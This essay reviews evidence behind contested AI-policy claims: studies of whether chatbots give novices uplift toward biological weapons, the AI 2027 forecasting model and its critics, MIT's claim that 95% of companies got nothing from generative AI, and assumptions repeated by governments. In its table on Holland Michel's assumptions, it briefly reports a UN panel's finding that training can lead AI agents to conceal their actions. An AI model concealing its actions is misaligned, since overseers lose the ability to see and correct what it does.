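1a3orn looked for evidence of marginal risk and evidence that lack of information is a real obstacle to making a weapon. The citations did not adequately support either claim. After experts spent more than 150 hours probing its models, Anthropic had reported that such models could speed up misuse compared with internet access alone, but it had not published the data. An overview paper contained no experiments and called the risks "still largely speculative".

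The only experiment was a classroom exercise in which students without scientific training asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic and got relevant information. It had no comparison group using a search engine. GovAI's paper cited this exercise twice, and two of its other sources also cited it, so what looked like several pieces of evidence was a single exercise. A follow-up study also lacked a comparison group. Apart from Anthropic's unpublished data, 1a3orn found nothing in the chain of citations that could have led to the conclusion that open models are safe.

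One of the follow-up study's researchers replied under the essay, agreeing that the study would have been more rigorous with a search-only group and that it did not show that current open models raise the risk. The researcher still expected future models to raise it, because a model can act as a cheap expert tutor. Other commenters pointed out that the essay described GovAI's paper as a call to ban powerful open models, although a footnote in the paper said that it did not claim existing models were already too risky. They also noted that the essay treated the paper as representative because AI policy people had praised it, but the four people the essay pointed to had all co-written it.

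Researchers have since made the missing comparison. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes early studies by OpenAI and RAND. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week randomised laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on computer-based work.

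| Study | Participants | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, using GPT-4 | 100 people | At most a mild gain in accuracy, not statistically significant |
| RAND | Teams planning attacks | No significant difference in how viable the plans were |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices in a laboratory | 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices at computers | 4.16 times as accurate |

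The laboratory result is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. Four of 77 people succeeded with AI and five of 76 succeeded without it, and the 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. The computer-based result is large, but only ten people took the written tests.

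*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a November 2026 reanalysis, changed how the laboratory trial's results should be interpreted. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans worked with colleagues at RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio to review participants' notebooks and chat logs. Under the original coding, 56 people in the AI group had got a planning step right, and 12 of them (21 per cent) then succeeded at the bench. The reanalysis found that only 29 had a workable plan, so their success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41 per cent. The AI models had often given wrong advice, and 2026 models no longer make those mistakes.

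Current models may therefore help novices more than the trial suggests, but the reanalysis did not test novices with newer models. SecureBio also has a long-standing position on the question. Two of the people behind the 2023 classroom exercise worked there. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) uses SecureBio scientists' own laboratory experience to argue that inexperience is a weak safeguard.

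1a3orn was right about the 2023 papers, but the lack of a control group did not rule out a real danger. There is now good evidence that AI helps novices with computer-based biology, while its effect on hands-on work is uncertain. The later trials mostly used closed models, so claims about open models also require evidence of how the two compare.

Developers of open models can choose a convenient baseline too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates an open model's effect on biological weapons risk as "Limited", but its biological tests compare the model only with 12 other open models, not with internet access alone.

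### The forecasting model behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI automating coding and then becoming superintelligent, both in 2027. A forecasting model supported the date, based partly on measurements of AI's "time horizon" by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of coding task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

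The best-known critic is titotal, who later raised the wording error in the LEAP survey. A central objection in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) was that there was little justification for "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before.

An example with invented numbers shows why the curve matters. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Even infinitely many doublings would then take 5 / (1 − 0.9), or 50 months, in total.

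| Starting point | Doublings needed to reach one-month tasks | Time if doublings stay at five months | Time if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour tasks | 7.4 | 37 months | 27 months |
| One-minute tasks | 13.3 | 66 months | 38 months |

If the forecast starts with AI that can handle only tasks one-sixtieth as long, the result comes 29 months later under steady growth but 11 months later under the accelerating curve. A forecast like this depends more on the choice of curve than on what AI can do today.

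Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, checked the critique for errors before it appeared and had already released a revised model on 8 June 2025. titotal accepted that the revision met some of the objections but thought that most still stood. The critique is good evidence for Lifland's reply that even a flawed model is worth publishing because it shows where the estimates come from and lets others criticise them.

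Davies, another critic, complains that *AI 2027* cites reports that do not support its predictions. A reader can test this by checking each footnote. A report on what AI could do in 2025 may support the scenario's starting point, but it cannot show how fast AI will progress afterwards.

The group then revised its forecast dates in both directions in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, also compared it with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

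| Date | Forecast or finding |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The scenario places full automation of coding in 2027 |
| December 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" is late 2029 |
| February 2026 | Measured progress in 2025 was about 65% of the scenario's pace (revised to 75% in July) |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median moves to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Dates become slightly earlier |
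| November 2026 | All the update's authors expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown |

At the automated coder milestone, a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. At the superhuman AI researcher milestone, it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their original method had "huge weaknesses". One was that people disagreed about superexponential growth in ways that led to "vastly different predictions". This was close to what titotal had argued 14 months earlier.

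The November forecast rests mainly on newer evidence, METR's investigation of Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent 11 weeks on the investigation and estimated that scores on an internal index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that AI now caused about 80 per cent of the extra speed. AI alone would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1)). Under other assumptions, METR's estimate of the total speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, which would put AI's effect between 1.1 and 2.5 times.

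This claim traces back to a guess, which METR openly labels as one. METR also concluded that growth in training compute could not explain the acceleration, but it removed the specific evidence from the public version. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR on this point, much as readers in 2023 had to trust Anthropic about biology.

A reader needs to judge the 2025 model's argument separately from its conclusion, which could be right even though the model was weak. The scenario predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, but Todd found that most other forecasters had erred in the opposite direction. If AI does automate AI research in 2027, that will not justify the old curve, because a poor calculation can produce a roughly correct date. Titotal's objections to the curve also do not refute the current forecast, which relies on other evidence.

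### The claim that 95 per cent of companies got nothing from AI

In summer 2025, the NANDA project at the MIT Media Lab published *The GenAI Divide*, which claimed that 95 per cent of organisations were getting zero return from generative AI. *Fortune* put it differently in a headline: "95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing". The figure spread widely, and news reports linked it to a fall in technology shares that August.

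The team interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects. It reported how far organisations had got with two kinds of tool:

| Tool | Investigated it | Ran a pilot | Implemented it successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbots such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Custom or task-specific tools | 60% | 20% | 5% |

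The 95 per cent covers every organisation that did not succeed with a custom tool, including the 80 per cent that never piloted one. Of those that did pilot one, 25 per cent succeeded (5 in every 20). For general chatbots, 80 per cent of those that ran a pilot succeeded (40 in every 50). Neither figure supports *Fortune*'s headline. If the 5 per cent comes from the 52 interviews, it represents two or three organisations.

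The definition of success was also strict. Users or executives had to report a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, so a tool that saved staff a little time could count as a failure. Saying that a pilot had "zero return" is a much stronger claim than saying it missed this standard. The report doesn't compare AI pilots with ordinary software projects either, so it can't show whether the pilots fail unusually often.

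Critics soon attacked the sample and the definition. The report had already partly answered them by describing its figures as "directionally accurate" and acknowledging that they came from interviews, not company accounts. It also found that workers at more than 90 per cent of the companies surveyed used personal AI tools for their jobs, a possible benefit that figures on official projects would miss.

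A Wharton survey of about 800 business leaders later that year found that roughly three-quarters saw a positive return from generative AI. This does not refute the NANDA figure, because the survey used a looser test and the leaders were judging their own spending. AI companies' revenue has risen greatly since then, which shows that customers keep paying, but some may be paying for tools that do not yet bring a profit. The 2025 evidence supports the narrower claim that few of the organisations studied had got clear financial results from custom tools.

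### Assumptions that governments repeat

Holland Michel (2023) argued in *Recalibrating assumptions on AI* that governments had built AI policy on claims they repeated without good evidence. The paper, written for the British institute Chatham House, draws on national strategies, bills and technical literature.

Holland Michel's best example is a 2017 forecast by the consulting firm PwC that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. The United Arab Emirates used the forecast to estimate its own gains. In a 2022 paper, the Australian government wrote that "it has been estimated" that AI could add more than $20 trillion. Holland Michel thinks this was probably the same forecast, since $15.7 trillion is a little over $20 trillion in Australian dollars. Someone who found both numbers might think two groups of economists had studied the question.

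Later events have treated the four assumptions in the paper differently:

| Assumption | Holland Michel's objection | Later events |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do any task that needs human intelligence | It imitates narrow abilities and may fail at some tasks for many years | Stronger for computer-based work; still unproven as a claim about every task |
| More data makes a country better at AI | Data must suit the purpose, and collecting it creates risks | Partly undercut, since Todd also credits reinforcement learning, more computing time per answer and better software for agents |
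| Countries must adopt AI faster than their rivals | Racing can conflict with the public interest | Governments still act on it, but that does not show it is true |
| Developers can build ethics into AI | Institutions have to change as well | Undercut so far; the UN panel found that current training can lead AI agents to conceal their actions |

The objection to the first assumption has held up least well. Holland Michel noted in April 2023 that nobody had deployed driverless cars at scale, but by spring 2025 Waymo was selling more than 250,000 driverless rides a week. The paper's warning that success on a computer does not prove success in the physical world has held up better, as the laboratory trial suggests.

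Holland Michel also recommends giving AI's failures more weight than its successes when judging whether it is ready for use. This is defensible for a system that could wrongly send someone to prison. But a reader who used the same weighting to forecast AI's development would be slow to notice progress.

### Recurring faults on both sides

People who want stricter rules and people who resist them make the same mistakes:

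| Fault | Among those who want stricter rules | Among those who resist rules or promote AI |
|---|---|---|
| Circular citation | Several papers on biological weapons lead back to one classroom exercise | PwC's forecast reappears in another currency as if it were a separate estimate |
| Headline stronger than the text | The title of *Q3.5 Timelines Update* leaves out the condition that nobody deliberately slows AI down | "1,000 state AI bills", most of which would not bind AI developers |
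| Worst case presented as typical | GovAI's paper cites GPT-4 ordering a chemical, but a tester had first given it four specialist tools | 1a3orn describes a proposal to assess models before release as a ban |
| Missing base rate | The classroom exercise had no group that used only a search engine | 1a3orn compares the danger with the 2001 anthrax attacks, which killed five people, and leaves out pandemics |
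| Unfalsifiable claim | "Future" models will help attackers, with no date or test | Chip tracking needs validation at global scale before any law can require it |

These examples cannot show which side makes such mistakes more often. Commercial interests also lead to these errors, as in the withdrawn paper that attributed 80 per cent of ransomware attacks to AI.

Some publications avoid these faults. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes training the company's open model to be as capable as possible at biological and cyber tasks. Even then, the model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's "High" risk level for biology. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its release was safe, but readers can see from the title that the result is meant as a worst case. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism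 Event* ends with nine predictions that events could prove wrong. *AI 2027* also made specific predictions, so its authors could later report that progress had been slower than they expected.

### Open and hidden advocacy

Readers can allow for a report's position more easily when the report argues for it openly. 1a3orn's essay openly opposes restrictions on open models, and its title is an accusation. GovAI's paper also states its recommendations plainly, but 1a3orn fairly complained that the paper's citations on biology looked stronger than they were.

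*The GenAI Divide* is harder to classify because it reads like a market survey but recommends AI agents that remember and learn. It names NANDA's own framework among the foundations for such agents. A reader who knows only that the figure came "from MIT" would not suspect that the project had a stake in what companies buy.

To detect hidden advocacy, a reader can compare a report's recommendations with its authors' other work and look for the best evidence against those recommendations. If the report leaves out a well-known contrary study, the reader should find that study before relying on the report.
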